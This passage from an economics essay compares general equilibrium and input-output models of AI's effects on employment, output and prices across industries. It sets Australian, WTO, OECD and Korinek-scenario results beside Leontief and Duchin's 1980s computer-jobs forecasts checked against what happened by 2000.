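Closure is also why many CGE models cannot forecast unemployment. Lennox and Dixon write that their model has "no unemployment". However much work AI takes over, wages adjust until every worker has a job, as in the last row of the two-industry table. They chose this assumption to focus on long-run movement between occupations. It is defensible for 2050, but it means the model cannot forecast unemployment in 2028.

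Letting total employment vary does not solve the problem by itself. Carpena and Galle extend their model so that people can fail to find a job, but the share of each group in work rises and falls with the group's average wage. Since all wages rise in their simulation, overall employment rises too, by 2.6 percent. The model therefore cannot produce a spell of joblessness among displaced clerks while average wages are rising.

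To produce unemployment in a general equilibrium model, a modeler has to add obstacles to adjustment. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute, adds two. Workers who lose office jobs search less effectively for work in other occupations, and employers are slow to cut pay, so they cut jobs instead. The modeler then has to supply the time people take to find new work as an input. The model still leaves out one of the effects that would worry a government most, in which lower employment reduces sales and leads to further job losses.

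### A shortcut to total output

If the question is only how much AI adds to total output, much of this machinery may be unnecessary. The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that, in a competitive economy,

change in total output (%) ≈ industry's sales ÷ GDP × industry's productivity gain (%)

The US accounting industry's $231 billion of output is about 0.8 percent of a GDP of some $29 trillion, so a 10 percent productivity gain in accounting would raise national output by about 0.08 percent. This calculation multiplies the industry's output as a share of GDP by its productivity gain, and uses no elasticity. Baqaee explains that when every buyer pays the same price, they all put the same value on one more unit, so total output doesn't depend on which of them gets it.

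The two-industry example is consistent with the theorem. Services sell 153.8 units, which is 77 percent of the economy's final spending of 200. Cutting labor by 10 percent lowers their unit costs by 6 percent, and 77 percent of 6 is 4.6 percent, which is also the average fall in the prices that final buyers pay. The theorem covers only the gain when the amounts of labor and capital stay the same. In the full-employment version, real output rises by about 7 percent because owners also supply more capital at the same return.

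Economists have applied the theorem to tasks instead of industries to estimate AI's effect on the whole economy. They multiply the share of GDP in tasks that AI could affect, the share of those tasks that are profitable to automate, the average cost saving, and labor's share of value added. Daron Acemoglu of MIT did this in 2024, as did Aghion and Bunel (2024) in *AI and Growth*, using their own reading of the evidence. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the inputs side by side.

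| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labor's share of value added in exposed tasks | 53.5% | 57% |
| Gain in total factor productivity over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

No input differs by more than a factor of three, but the differences all move the result in the same direction, and multiplied together they make the answers differ by a factor of about ten. Aghion and Bunel's other method, a comparison with earlier technological revolutions, gives an even larger gain of 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year. Korinek and colleagues use a closely related formula and get 0.7 to 13.4 percent over six years, depending on the scenario.

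These economists disagree about what AI can do, how soon firms will find it worth using, and how much it will save them, but hardly at all about how an economy works. A CGE model with 45 industries needs the same three inputs, so its extra detail can't settle the dispute.

### Large changes and Baumol's effect

Hulten's formula is exact only for very small changes, because a large change alters the sales shares. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, compare electricity with the retailer Walmart. Each has sales of about 4 percent of US GDP, so the formula gives the same loss if either becomes less productive. That is hard to believe when electricity is scarce, because its users can't easily do without it. They spend more on it and its sales share rises, whereas Walmart's shoppers can go to another store.

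Their correction accounts for the change in the industry's share. To a second-order approximation, this means using the average of the share before and after the shock. Oil sales rose from about 2 percent of world GDP in 1972 to nearly 8 percent in 1980, and the correction raises the estimated damage from the oil shocks of the 1970s from 0.23 to 0.61 percent of world output.

The correction usually goes the other way for productivity gains. If accounting gets much cheaper and clients buy only a little more of it, the industry's share of spending shrinks, and each further improvement is worth less to the economy. In Jackson and Kanik's model, by contrast, AI producers' share grows as their products replace workers, so later improvements count for more than early ones. Hulten's formula can therefore overstate or understate the gains from the same technology, depending on whether the modeler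 enters it as better accounting or as better software.

The shrinking share has a counterpart in the labor market called the Baumol effect, which William Baumol described in 1967. When productivity grows quickly in some industries and slowly in others, and buyers don't switch much toward what has become cheaper, workers and spending move to the slow industries, where relative prices rise. In the full-employment version of the two-industry economy, the goods industry gained 2.4 jobs, assuming an elasticity of substitution of one between the two products. If buyers insist on equal quantities of each, an elasticity of zero, it gains 3.4 jobs. At an elasticity of 2 it gains 1.3, and services stop losing jobs only when the elasticity reaches about 3.3.

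Over long periods the effect is large. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that it took 20 percentage points off the growth of US total factor productivity between 1948 and 2014, as slow-growing industries took up a growing share of the economy. The effect may be weaker for AI. Lennox and Dixon find it modest because office tasks occur in nearly every industry, which makes the gains fairly even. It still gives forecasters a reason to look for new jobs in industries that neither use much AI nor sell to industries that do.

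### How far to trust the models

The best argument for CGE models is that they make a forecast internally consistent. Someone who predicts separately that AI will create jobs in construction, nursing and power generation can easily count the same displaced clerk three times. In a CGE model, that clerk can take only one job, and a household that saves on tax preparation can spend the money only once. The models also estimate absolute changes in wages. In Carpena and Galle's simulation, occupations' exposure to AI and their wage growth have a correlation of −0.84, so exposure alone gives a good idea of which occupations will do relatively badly, but not of whether their real wages will rise or fall.

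Defenders also point out that the models' assumptions are explicit, so a critic who doubts an elasticity of 0.5 can substitute another value and solve the model again, which isn't possible with an informal forecast. This advantage is real but easy to overrate, because published sensitivity analyses usually vary a few elasticities and leave the closure (the choice of which variables adjust to balance the model) unchanged.

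The obvious weakness of Lennox and Dixon's model is its number of parameters. Its 97 occupations and 45 industries form up to 4,365 combinations, each with one productivity parameter for augmentation and one for automation. Lennox and Dixon derive all of these from two exposure scores per occupation. Two more parameters govern how AI's productivity varies from task to task. Lennox and Dixon concede a "limited empirical basis" for them, though moving one across its plausible range roughly doubles the gain in GDP. They also apply a single import elasticity to every product, while noting that estimates differ considerably across products.

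A model calibrated to a single base year reproduces that year perfectly, even with quite different elasticities, so the fit is no evidence that the model is right. This makes errors harder to detect than in a statistical model estimated on thirty years of data, where a poor fit can reveal a problem.

Lennox and Dixon, Carpena and Galle, and Korinek and colleagues all make the standard assumption that markets are competitive. Under perfect competition, gaining or losing suppliers should not change a firm's unit costs, but Baqaee and his coauthors found that Belgian manufacturers' unit costs rose about 0.3 percent for each 1 percent of suppliers they lost and fell about as much for each 1 percent they gained. If AI drives small accounting firms out of business, or lets many new ones start, their clients' costs may change in ways that a competitive model rules out.

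Tests of whole models against later events are much rarer, and the best-known ones concern trade agreements. For AI there is little to test yet, since a model that compares two equilibria twenty years apart gives no forecast for next year. A useful test would enter the AI adoption that actually took place into the model and compare the predicted changes in jobs and prices elsewhere with the actual ones. This would remove the uncertainty about the technology, so the remaining errors would come from the elasticities and the closure.

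## What the models predict for AI

Several groups of economists have put AI into general equilibrium models, with widely different results. AI adds 1.6 percent to GDP by 2030 in one scenario and 29.8 percent over about two decades in another. Some models exclude unemployment by assumption, while in the most extreme scenario nearly one in five office workers has no job. These differences come partly from assumptions about AI and partly from how the models work. Lennox and Dixon's Australian model is the best starting point for separating the two because its results cover every industry and occupation and include a series of sensitivity tests.

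### Australia after two decades of AI

Lennox and Dixon find that workers end up doing 44.2 percent of their former tasks without AI and another 46.7 percent with its help. Equipment running AI takes over the remaining 9.1 percent.

Real GDP ends up 29.8 percent higher than it would be without AI, but 10.1 percentage points of that come directly from more productive tasks. Nearly all the rest comes from the capital that firms add at the model's fixed rate of return. To pay for it, households save more, and investment rises from 34.5 to 40.7 percent of GDP. Household consumption, which Lennox and Dixon use to measure welfare, therefore rises by only 16.2 percent.

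Labor's share of income falls from 60.0 to 52.4 percent. But GDP grows enough that, with employment unchanged, income per worker still rises by roughly 13 percent, while income from capital grows by more than half. Real wages rise in almost every occupation, most of all in manual work, though those of keyboard operators fall slightly.

The job figures are small differences between much larger numbers. In the model, AI saves the work of 4.7 million people in a workforce of 17.3 million, and growth in output creates exactly as much new work because the modelers held total employment fixed. If growth replaced only 95 percent of the lost work, about 234,000 people, or 1.4 percent of the workforce, would have no job.

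The same thing happens within occupations. AI saves the work of 119,500 accountants, auditors and company secretaries, whom the Australian statistics count as one group, but rising output requires 121,600 more, for a net gain of 2,100 jobs. An error of 2 percent in either figure could turn that gain into a loss. Bookkeepers and accounting clerks, whose work AI can automate more fully, lose a net 21,100 jobs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a similar split between accountants and bookkeepers using a quite different method.

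In the simulation, clerical and administrative staff lose 187,000 jobs and professionals lose 78,000, while technicians and tradespeople gain 124,000 and machine operators and drivers gain 75,000. The net movement between broad occupational groups is less than 2 percent of the workforce. Employment in individual occupations changes by between −22 and +13 percent, which Lennox and Dixon call moderate by historical standards. In the decade to 2024, 21 Australian occupations grew by more than half and seven shrank by more than 15 percent. The comparison is imperfect because the workforce grew 25 percent over that decade but doesn't grow in the simulation.

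### Which industries gain workers

The table gives results for ten of the 45 industries. The labor column shows how much the change in labor raises or lowers each industry's value added, in percentage points, so it is positive if the industry gains labor and negative if it loses labor. In an industry where wages make up half of value added, −4 means roughly 8 percent less labor.

| Industry | Direct gain from AI (points) | Contribution of labor (points) | Change in value added (%) |
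|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery and equipment manufacturing | 17.3 | +59.7 | +128 |
| Metal products | 10.2 | +10.4 | +50 |
| Mining other than fossil fuels | 6.4 | +9.1 | +61 |
| Internet and telecommunications | 11.5 | +8.6 | +50 |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 15.9 | +1.9 | +32 |
| Computer systems design | 17.7 | −0.5 | +32 |
| Health care | 13.2 | −4.4 | +15 |
| Retail | 10.7 | −6.5 | +19 |
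| Insurance and superannuation (pensions) | 13.7 | −8.2 | +20 |
| Public administration | 14.6 | −8.9 | +17 |

An industry's own gain from AI is a poor guide to whether it will need more workers. Machinery makers and computer systems designers get almost the same direct gain, but machinery makers add a lot of labor while computer systems designers lose a little. The difference comes from demand, because firms across the economy buy equipment to automate tasks and much of the added demand goes to machinery makers. Lennox and Dixon warn that this result depends on a small starting base and on their assumption that the new equipment resembles what firms already buy.

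Health care may be the most surprising industry to lose jobs, since people often expect it to absorb displaced office workers. Its output rises 15 percent, but AI and additional capital would let the existing staff deliver almost 20 percent more, so the industry needs less labor. The simulation ends with about 14,000 fewer nurses and midwives. This result depends on exposure scores under which AI could help with 67 percent of a nurse's tasks, and on treating public and private consumption as the choice of a single household. In practice, governments decide how many people work in Australia's hospitals, schools and public offices, and a government with higher tax revenue might choose to hire.

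The gains in mining are less well supported. Lennox and Dixon shift foreign demand for every Australian export outward by 10 percent to allow for AI adoption abroad. This shift and cheap capital cause fossil fuel mining to grow by 61 percent. The model puts no limit on mineral deposits, and it applies the same shift to coal and gas as to tourism. Growth is plausible for metals used in electrical equipment, but the 2050 figure for fossil fuels is very weak evidence about the effects of AI.

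For the industries that supply AI, the outcome follows closely from an assumed recipe. Lennox and Dixon don't model a separate AI industry. Instead, each dollar spent on AI services buys fixed amounts of other industries' products:

| Input to AI services | Share of cost | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery and equipment, such as AI chips | 35.0% | Imported |
| Internet and telecommunications | 21.0% | Domestic |
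| Computer services for developing and training AI | 20.0% | Imported |
| Electricity | 12.6% | Domestic |
| Computer services for adapting AI to customers | 10.0% | Domestic |
| Other utilities | 1.4% | Domestic |

More than half of the spending leaves the country. The rest accounts for 22 percentage points of the 50 percent growth in internet and telecommunications, and nearly 13 points of the 45 percent growth in electricity. A model of the United States, where several of the leading AI companies are based, would presumably direct much more of the spending to domestic computer services, which could turn that industry's small loss of labor into a gain.

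Prices are the least informative part of the results, because the model gives only relative prices. Wages rise relative to the price of equipment and AI services, which encourages further automation. The output of industries that use little AI or face strong demand becomes more expensive relative to the rest, as the Baumol effect implies. Australia also has to sell its exports more cheaply relative to its imports. Lennox and Dixon report the direction of these changes but no figures by industry, so the results don't show how much less an audit, for example, would cost.

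### The spread of gains across tasks

Exposure scores don't show how much AI helps with a task, so Lennox and Dixon assume that the gains vary from task to task according to a formula:

share of tasks with a gain above g = 1 − exp(−(κ/g)^α)

g is the factor by which AI multiplies a worker's output on a task, κ sets the general level of the gains, and α determines their spread. When α is low, AI helps enormously on a fair number of tasks, and when α is high, it helps about equally on all of them. Lennox and Dixon choose κ so that the share of tasks on which AI would help at all if it were free equals the exposure score.

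The average augmentation score is 0.638. At that score, AI at least doubles output on 0.8 percent of tasks if α is 7, on 3 percent if α is 5 (the value in the main simulation), and on 12 percent if α is 3. All three values of α fit the same exposure score, but lowering α from 7 to 3 more than doubles the GDP gain. The nine alternative simulations give GDP gains of 18.3 to 45.9 percent.

Conventional elasticities matter far less. Changing the elasticities of substitution in production from 0.25 to 0.75 changes the GDP gain by only 2.6 percentage points. In a companion paper, *Generative AI and Occupational Change in Australia*, Lennox and Dixon (2026) varied the shift in export demand from zero to 20 percent, and the GDP gain rose from 27.4 to 32.6 percent.

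Another parameter sets how much the tasks that suit AI assistance overlap with those that suit full automation. If they largely overlap, assistance is usually chosen because it scores higher, and the automated share of tasks falls from 9.1 to 4.9 percent. With less overlap, the share rises to 12.5 percent. Changing this parameter also changes which occupations and industries lose workers, whereas changing α mostly scales every gain and loss by a similar proportion. A forecaster who cares only about the ranking of industries can therefore use a poor estimate of α, but needs to know how much the two sets of tasks overlap.

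### Spillovers across borders

Some second-order effects reach other countries through trade, which an Australian model can represent only crudely. In *Through the looking glass*, a World Trade Organization (WTO) staff paper, Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues (2025) simulate AI in a model of world trade in which many industries buy from one another. AI affects the model economy by taking over tasks from workers and making trade cheaper. In the most favorable scenario, global GDP is 13.2 percent higher after 15 years than it would be without AI.

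The WTO's *Making trade and AI work together to the benefit of all* (2026) assumes, for example, that AI cuts translation costs by 25.5 percent and logistics costs by 19.5 percent. Both figures come from a survey of businesses about AI's potential, so the forecast that world trade will grow by about a third more than without AI rests partly on what firms hope AI will do.

The predicted gain in global GDP ranges only from 12.0 to 13.2 percent across three scenarios, which differ in how far poorer countries catch up and in which workers AI helps most. The forecast is less certain than this narrow range suggests, because all three scenarios start from Aghion and Bunel's estimates of US productivity growth. Their ten-year gain is about ten times Daron Acemoglu's, and starting from his estimate would presumably have changed the result much more than switching between scenarios does.

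In the WTO's projections, the workers whose productivity rises most don't keep much of the gain, which reaches other people through lower prices, higher profits and demand for work that AI does not do. In the first scenario, AI raises the productivity of high-skilled workers most, but their real income rises by only 3.4 percent, compared with 7.2 percent for low-skilled workers and 17.6 percent for capital. In the second scenario, medium-skilled workers get the largest productivity gains instead, and countries with weak digital infrastructure partly catch up. Medium-skilled workers' income rises by 2.8 percent in both scenarios.

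Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, concentrate on how countries affect one another. They work at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and Harvard's Growth Lab, and their model covers 76 economies, linked by input-output tables for 2019. They calculate the gain in each industry's productivity over ten years as

task gain × share of tasks exposed × increase in adoption

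The productivity gain on tasks exposed to AI is set at 30 percent, the average from three experiments. Exposure is highest in information technology services (52 percent of tasks) and finance (48 percent). The adoption estimates rest on the assumption that AI spreads like earlier technologies. Ten years after a user-friendly version appeared, electricity had reached 23 percent of US firms, computers and the internet 40 percent of firms, and mobile phones 60 percent of individuals. If adoption in finance rises by 40 percentage points, the industry's productivity rises by 0.30 × 0.48 × 0.40, or 5.8 percent. Across scenarios, industry productivity gains range from about 1 percent in farming, fishing and wood products to more than 10 percent in finance, telecommunications and professional services.

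In the central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in income per person, depending on the country. Rapid adoption makes the gains about 50 percent larger on average, and slow adoption makes them 40 percent smaller. Industries with large productivity gains cut their prices, which benefits their foreign customers. Cheaper imports account for up to half of the total gain in the OECD's Latin American and Central and Eastern European members.

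Falling prices abroad also hurt a country's exporters. Filippucci and colleagues modeled a country that goes without AI while all the others adopt it. It still buys cheaper imports, but foreign rivals undercut its exports, and its income rises little. The loss is worst for countries that sell knowledge-intensive services such as finance. An accounting firm with foreign clients could lose work without replacing anyone with AI, and a purely national input-output table would miss this spillover. Yıldırım (2026), who worked on the same model and has since run it for Europe, concludes that adopting AI at home and staying open to trade complement each other.

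The adoption figures are the weak point. For India, Filippucci and colleagues put current intensive use of AI by firms at either 0.04 percent or about 9.3 percent, because their statistical prediction and several surveys give different results. Their baseline exposure figures are based on the language models of 2023, so they probably understate what current systems can do. In that baseline, 20 to 40 percent of tasks are exposed, depending on the country. A broader measure, which adds software built on those models, raises the range to between just over 30 and 60 percent.

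The model also leaves out the production of AI, so it includes no surge in orders for chips, data centers or electricity, and no jobs from supplying them. Like Lennox and Dixon, Filippucci and colleagues hold employment constant, in their case as a share of the population. Their simulations can show gains in income and changes in prices, but workers who leave one industry always find work in another.

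### Unemployment without industries

Korinek and colleagues drop that last assumption. Their model runs to 2030 and divides workers into only two groups. Cognitive workers hold management, professional, sales and office jobs, and AI can do some of their tasks. All other workers, such as electricians and construction workers, have no direct exposure to AI. Displaced cognitive workers mostly look for jobs in the other group.

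| Result in 2030 | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Effect on jobs | Unemployment 0.1 points higher | Cognitive employment about 4% lower | Nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and labor's share of income falls to 45 percent. Cognitive wages are 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI, while wages in other occupations are 34 percent higher. If nothing else changed, that 34 percent increase would raise total costs by about 20 percent for a cleaning company whose wages are 60 percent of its costs, and the company would have to raise its prices or cut its service. The model has only one final product and no cleaning industry, so it cannot show which customers would pay the higher prices.

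The model probably understates how much displaced workers lose, because it assumes that anyone who changes group immediately earns the new group's wage. In the model, a manager who becomes an electrician is as good as any other electrician on the first day. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They also asked 10,980 US adults what they expect of AI and put the median answers into the model, which gave results close to the substantial scenario. The survey shows policymakers what the public expects, but it is weak evidence about what AI will do.

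The model's main advantage is that it predicts when effects will appear. Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so weak effects on employment today are compatible with any of them. The Australian and trade models don't provide this timing, because they describe the total change over a decade or more.

### What each model can forecast

The models answer different questions, and none of them forecasts jobs, prices and dates together for individual industries.

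| Model | Jobs in other industries | Prices in other industries | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lennox and Dixon | Labor in 45 industries and 97 occupations, with total employment fixed | Direction of relative prices | Two equilibria about twenty years apart |
| Bekkers and colleagues | Income of capital and of three skill groups | Trade costs, partly set by a business survey | Total change over 15 years |
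| Filippucci and colleagues | Workers change sector, but the employed share of the population is fixed | Prices of output, imports and exports | Total change over ten years, at three adoption speeds |
| Korinek and colleagues | Unemployment, and employment in two occupational groups | Wages in the two groups | Path to 2030 |

A government planning unemployment benefits would have to use the model by Korinek and colleagues, while a college choosing courses would look to Lennox and Dixon's. Combining the two would be inconsistent, because the Australian wages and industry sizes hold only if everybody has a job. They would no longer hold if, for example, each Australian industry were given a share of the unemployment from the extreme scenario.

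### Agreement and its sources

In all three models, office work declines relative to manual work. Clerks lose the most jobs in the model for Australia, low-skilled workers gain about twice as much income as high-skilled workers in the WTO's scenarios, and cognitive workers move into other occupations in Korinek and colleagues' model. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. All three models start from ratings of what AI can do, or an equivalent assumption, that give office tasks high exposure and physical tasks low exposure. None of them allows for a rapid advance in robotics. Displaced workers therefore move toward jobs that were assumed to be safe.

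Predictions for particular industries differ more. Finance becomes much more productive in both the Australian and the OECD work, and in the Australian work it also loses labor. Electricity and telecommunications expand in the Australian work as suppliers of AI, an effect that Filippucci and colleagues exclude. The predicted growth in Australian mining depends on an assumed rise in export demand, so it offers little guidance for a country that imports its metals.

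Much of the difference in predicted gains comes from the AI shock each model assumes. As a rough check, Lennox and Dixon compare their GDP gain for Australia, 1.31 percent a year over two decades, with an earlier OECD study by Filippucci and coauthors. That study puts AI's contribution in Canada, the G7 country most like Australia, at 0.86 percent a year, but it assumes that adoption cannot exceed 80 percent. Lennox and Dixon scale this up to full adoption and get about 1.1 percent. With similar adoption, the two quite different models differ by about 0.2 points a year. In a single model by Korinek and colleagues, the GDP gain ranges from 1.6 to 32 percent, depending on assumptions about AI and how easily workers find new jobs.

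The main difference between the models themselves is how they treat capital. Under Lennox and Dixon's fixed rate of return, added capital accounts for about two thirds of the GDP gain. Korinek and colleagues let capital respond more slowly because their period ends in 2030, and part of the gain goes to capital owners as a higher return. With a fixed capital stock, the Australian gain would probably be closer to the 10 points that come directly from AI.

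That choice also affects which industries gain jobs. As households save more, the shift in spending away from consumption takes 9.6 points off the growth of Australian health care, while the industry's loss of labor takes off only 4.4. If AI needed less new capital than Lennox and Dixon assume, or foreign investors paid for more of it, health care might gain workers instead of losing them. Their sensitivity tests vary the technology, the elasticities and export demand, but not the fixed rate of return that produces this result.

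## What forecasters said about computers and jobs

Nobody can check the AI projections yet, but economists made the same kind of projection for computers in the 1980s, and its target year has passed. Leontief and Faye Duchin of New York University projected how office computers, robots and computer-controlled machine tools would change American jobs up to 2000, in a study published as a report in 1984 and as a book in 1986. As in the recent work on AI, they started from judgments about which tasks machines could do, converted them into labor coefficients for each industry, and traced the effects through purchases between industries.

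### From word processors to labor coefficients

According to Hunt and Hunt's (1986) review of forecasts for office work, *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, Leontief and Duchin started with BEA's input-output tables and census-based data on occupations. They then changed the coefficients one technology at a time, using case studies where they could find them and their own judgment elsewhere. In the model, investment depended on each industry's growth, so an expanding industry ordered more equipment and created work for the companies that made it.

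For each occupation, the calculation multiplies three numbers:

cut in labor per unit of output = share of working time affected × share of workers with the machine × labor saved

Leontief and Duchin assumed that word processors would affect all of a typist's working time, that 70 percent of typists would have one by 1990, and that the machine would save 80 percent of the labor. Under these assumptions, the typing labor needed per unit of output would fall by 56 percent. They assumed that 24 percent of secretaries typed full time and the rest typed for a fifth of the day, so word processors would cut secretarial labor by about 22 percent. They lowered secretarial labor further to account for networked office equipment.

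Leontief and Duchin took their figure of 80 percent savings from a trade magazine. They also cited a study of a law firm that suggested savings of up to 50 percent and a study of a research organization that found 20 percent. With 20 percent, the cut in typing labor would have been 14 percent instead of 56. Hunt and Hunt objected that Leontief and Duchin had used the most optimistic figure without explaining why the others were less reasonable.

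The study had four scenarios. The first allowed no new automation or other technical change after 1980. The second added computers slowly and the third quickly. All three used BLS's projected final demand and required more workers than the country was likely to have. For the fourth, Leontief and Duchin therefore scaled down the third scenario's demand until the number of jobs matched the expected labor force. Total employment in the fourth scenario is thus an assumption, as it is in Lennox and Dixon's model of Australia.

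The economy of 2000 would need 8 to 12 percent less labor with computers than with unchanged technology, according to the National Academies' *Technology and Employment* (1987). Hunt and Hunt report that in the fourth scenario, total employment grows 34 percent from 1982 to 1995. The number of professionals grows 59 percent, but the number of managers grows only 11 percent, and clerical employment falls from 18.0 to 17.8 million. The clerical forecast was bold because clerical workers had gone from just under one in ten American workers in 1940 to one in five in 1980, according to Hunt and Hunt's chapter in the National Research Council's *Computer Chips and Paper Clips* (1987).

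### The projections against employment in 2000

Leontief and Duchin concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the workforce could adapt to the new mix of jobs. US unemployment averaged 4.0 percent that year, so they were right. This is weak evidence for the model, because the fourth scenario assumed full employment.

The projected labor saving of 8 to 12 percent cannot be checked directly, because nobody can observe the year 2000 without computers. Output per hour in American business rose by roughly 45 percent between 1980 and 2000, so a unit of output took about 30 percent less labor. That figure includes every source of productivity growth, so the saving from computers could have been 10 percent, or much more or less. It does show that an economy with frozen technology was a poor stand-in for what would have happened without computers.

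The occupational projections are easier to test, once the categories match. Leontief and Duchin used the classification from the 1970 census. In 1983 the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households, adopted a new classification that moved cashiers from clerical work to sales, accountants from the professions to management, and many shop managers to sales. The table below puts cashiers back among clerical workers. It compares growth rates instead of numbers of jobs, as BLS did when it checked its own projections for 1980 after similar revisions. The groups still don't match exactly, but the remaining differences are too small to explain the largest gaps between projected and actual growth.

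| Occupational group | Projected growth, 1982–95 | Actual growth, 1983–95 | Actual growth, 1983–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals and technicians | +59% | +39% | +61% |
| Managers | +11% | +60% | +84% |
| Sales workers, without cashiers | +36% | +26% | +37% |
| Clerical workers, with cashiers | −1% | +15% | +18% |
| Craft workers | +41% | +10% | +21% |
| Operatives and laborers | +37% | +12% | +14% |
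| Service workers | +55% | +22% | +32% |
| Farm workers | +46% | −2% | −8% |
| All jobs | +34% | +24% | +34% |

Total employment took until 2000 to grow as much as the scenario had projected for 1995. The last column is therefore the better test of the mix of jobs, although it gives computers five more years to spread. By that test, the projections for professionals and sales workers were almost exact. Leontief and Duchin were also right that the clerical share of employment would stop growing. It fell from about 18 percent in 1983 to 16 percent in 2000. But they expected the number of clerical workers to fall, and it rose by about 3 million. They were furthest off on managers, whose numbers grew far faster than any other group's.

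A naive forecast in which every group kept its 1983 share of jobs, and so grew 34 percent by 2000, would have been slightly more accurate overall than the projections. Its average error, weighted by group size, is about 19 percentage points, against 23 for the projections. It is also more accurate when the comparison uses shares of employment in 1995.

### Adoption, demand or method

The occupational details give a fair idea of where the errors arose, though only a new run of the model with the actual technology and final demand of 2000 would separate them cleanly.

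Leontief and Duchin projected that the number of secretaries and typists would fall by only 7 percent by 1995, but the number of secretaries fell by about a third between 1983 and 2000. Reviewers at the time had faulted the study for assuming too fast a pace of adoption, and Hunt and Hunt thought it "impossible to believe" that word processors would save as much labor on average as the study assumed. The decline was presumably due in part to managers typing their own letters on personal computers, which a calculation about faster typists would miss.

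Clerical employment still grew because other jobs in the category increased. Leontief and Duchin projected that clerical employment, excluding secretaries, typists and cashiers, would fall 4 percent by 1995. It rose by roughly 30 percent between 1983 and 2000. Leontief and Duchin had assumed that any extra work generated by word processing would be temporary and that good management could eliminate it. Hunt and Hunt replied that offices buy word processors partly to produce more redrafts, form letters and updated reports. According to Hunt and Hunt, the economy added about 4 million clerical jobs in the decade to 1982. About 3 million came from general growth and 600,000 from the expansion of industries that employ many clerks. Up to 450,000 came from an increase in clerks' share of the staff within industries, whereas Leontief and Duchin projected that this share would fall in the following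 years.

Forecasters did overestimate how quickly firms would adopt robots. The National Academies describe an input-output study by Howell, who assumed that American industry would have between 72,000 and 285,000 robots in 1990. It had slightly more than 25,000 in 1986, so even his lowest assumption required the number to nearly triple in four years. Ayres and Miller estimated that the robots of the early 1980s could already displace 1.5 million workers, which is a measure of technical potential, as AI exposure scores are. Hunt and Hunt estimated expected use, allowing for the time firms take to invest, and predicted that robots would displace 68,000 to 134,000 workers by 1990.

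Final demand explains less of the error. BLS's projections for 1980 had underestimated the growth of total employment by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year, which over 13 years would add up to an error of 3 to 5 percent. Leontief and Duchin made a larger mistake about the size of the 1995 workforce, but they took that number from outside their model, so the mistake is not evidence about the input-output method. A more serious problem is that they left demand unchanged while office technology changed radically, which ruled out any extra sales from cheaper banking or insurance.

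The errors for farm, craft and service workers come from the study's design. In the study, computers were the only source of productivity growth and farms could make little use of them, so feeding a growing population required 46 percent more farm workers. Hunt and Hunt point out that no analyst, including Leontief and Duchin, expected such an increase, and they recommended a baseline in which each industry's productivity keeps growing at its usual rate. Input-output analysis allows such a baseline, but Leontief and Duchin chose not to use one.

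Almost none of these errors came from the part of the calculation that traces purchases between industries. Hunt and Hunt found that differences in growth between industries had only a modest effect on the occupational results. The study differed from the official projections mainly in the change it assumed in the labor each industry needs. They wrote that "it is the assumptions that drive the model, not vice versa". Because these first-order assumptions largely determined the outcome, the record of the 1980s is only a weak test of whether input-output tables can forecast second-order effects.

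### A Canadian model with a moving baseline

The economist Thomas McCurdy corrected part of this design in a study of Canada, *Some Employment, Income, and Occupational Effects of Microelectronic-Based Technical Change* (1987). He combined an input-output table for 39 industries and 80 occupations with equations for consumption, exports, imports, wages and profits, estimated on data from 1956 to 1983. In this model, higher productivity raised incomes, which raised purchases. He used Leontief and Duchin's three-part formula for office work, with many of their numbers, and took his factory data from an Austrian study.

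For each year, he calculated three versions of the economy. The first had no microelectronics. The second had the new technology but the same output, which showed how many workers the technology displaced. In the third, all the displaced workers had found new jobs, which showed how much more the country could produce. He didn't try to predict which path Canada would take between the second and third, because there was no data on how employers and workers respond to prices.

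In his main scenario, microelectronics displaced 5 to 6 percent of the workers required in 1990. If none of them found other work, the unemployment rate would be 3.2 points higher than without the technology. If all of them did, GDP would be 7.3 percent higher and hourly wages 7.2 percent higher. Many people would have to change occupation to be re-employed, since the economy would need 30 percent fewer machinists, 6 percent fewer clerical workers and 12 percent more professionals than without the technology.

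Forecast job displacement ranged from 2.8 percent, if exports were 5 percent higher, to 17.5 percent, if adoption was complete by 1990 and all the equipment was imported. Importing the equipment increased displacement because the jobs making it went abroad, as in the Australian model of AI.

McCurdy's most useful result is that his estimate of displacement barely depended on the baseline. He ran the main scenario against four baselines for Canada without microelectronics, and displacement stayed between 4.9 and 5.3 percent of the workers that the industries in his input-output table required. The unemployment rate in those baselines ranged from 3.1 percent, with technology frozen as in Leontief and Duchin's first scenario, to 15.4 percent, with the productivity trends of the 1970s continuing and the working week no longer getting shorter. Canada's actual rate in 1990 was about 8 percent.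 A model can thus give a stable estimate of what a technology changes even when its forecast of the resulting economy depends heavily on the baseline. McCurdy wrote that he had built the model to compare scenarios, not to predict levels.

The Canadian figure should not count as independent support for the American one, because both took their assumptions about how much office time computers would save largely from the same source. McCurdy justified this by arguing that a microprocessor should do about the same work in either country.

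### New kinds of work and the conditional defense

The broadest criticism was that such studies calculate how many people it takes to make today's products in a new way but leave out products that don't exist yet. The National Academies panel noted that input-output projections extend an existing table, which makes it difficult to account for new products. The panel found too little evidence for Leontief and Duchin's pessimistic outlook. Hunt and Hunt added that office technology might lead to new goods and services, or make existing ones cheap enough to sell to a mass market.

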